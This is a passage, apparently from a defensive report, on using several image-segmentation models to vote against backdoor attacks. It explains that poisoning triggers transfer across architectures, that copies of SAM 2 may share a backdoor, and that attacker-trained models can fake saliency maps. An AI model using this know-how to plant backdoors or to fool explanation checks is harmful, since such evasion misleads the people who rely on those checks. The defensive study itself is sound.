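| Those that at least two mark | Wolf kept | Sticker removed |

A majority vote is the only one of these rules that handles both errors. The farm could also send a picture to a person whenever the masks differ a lot, although ordinary errors would cause some of those differences. These results follow from the rules themselves. The attacks described above targeted one segmentation model at a time, so their success rates don't show how well a vote would work in practice.

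The models also have to differ in their training data and origin, not only in their design. In *Poisoning the Pixels*, the same kinds of trigger worked on three convolutional networks and three transformers, with an ASR of at least 88% for every network and attack in the main tests. Three different networks trained on the same poisoned pictures could therefore all make the same mistake, which would then win the vote. Three adapted copies of SAM 2 might share a backdoor if they all came from the same modified version.

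Comparing several saliency maps from one classifier offers even less protection. Fang and Choromanska trained models that produced false maps under Grad-CAM, the gradient method and VisualBackProp simultaneously. The maps can agree and still be wrong, because they all come from the model that the attacker trained.
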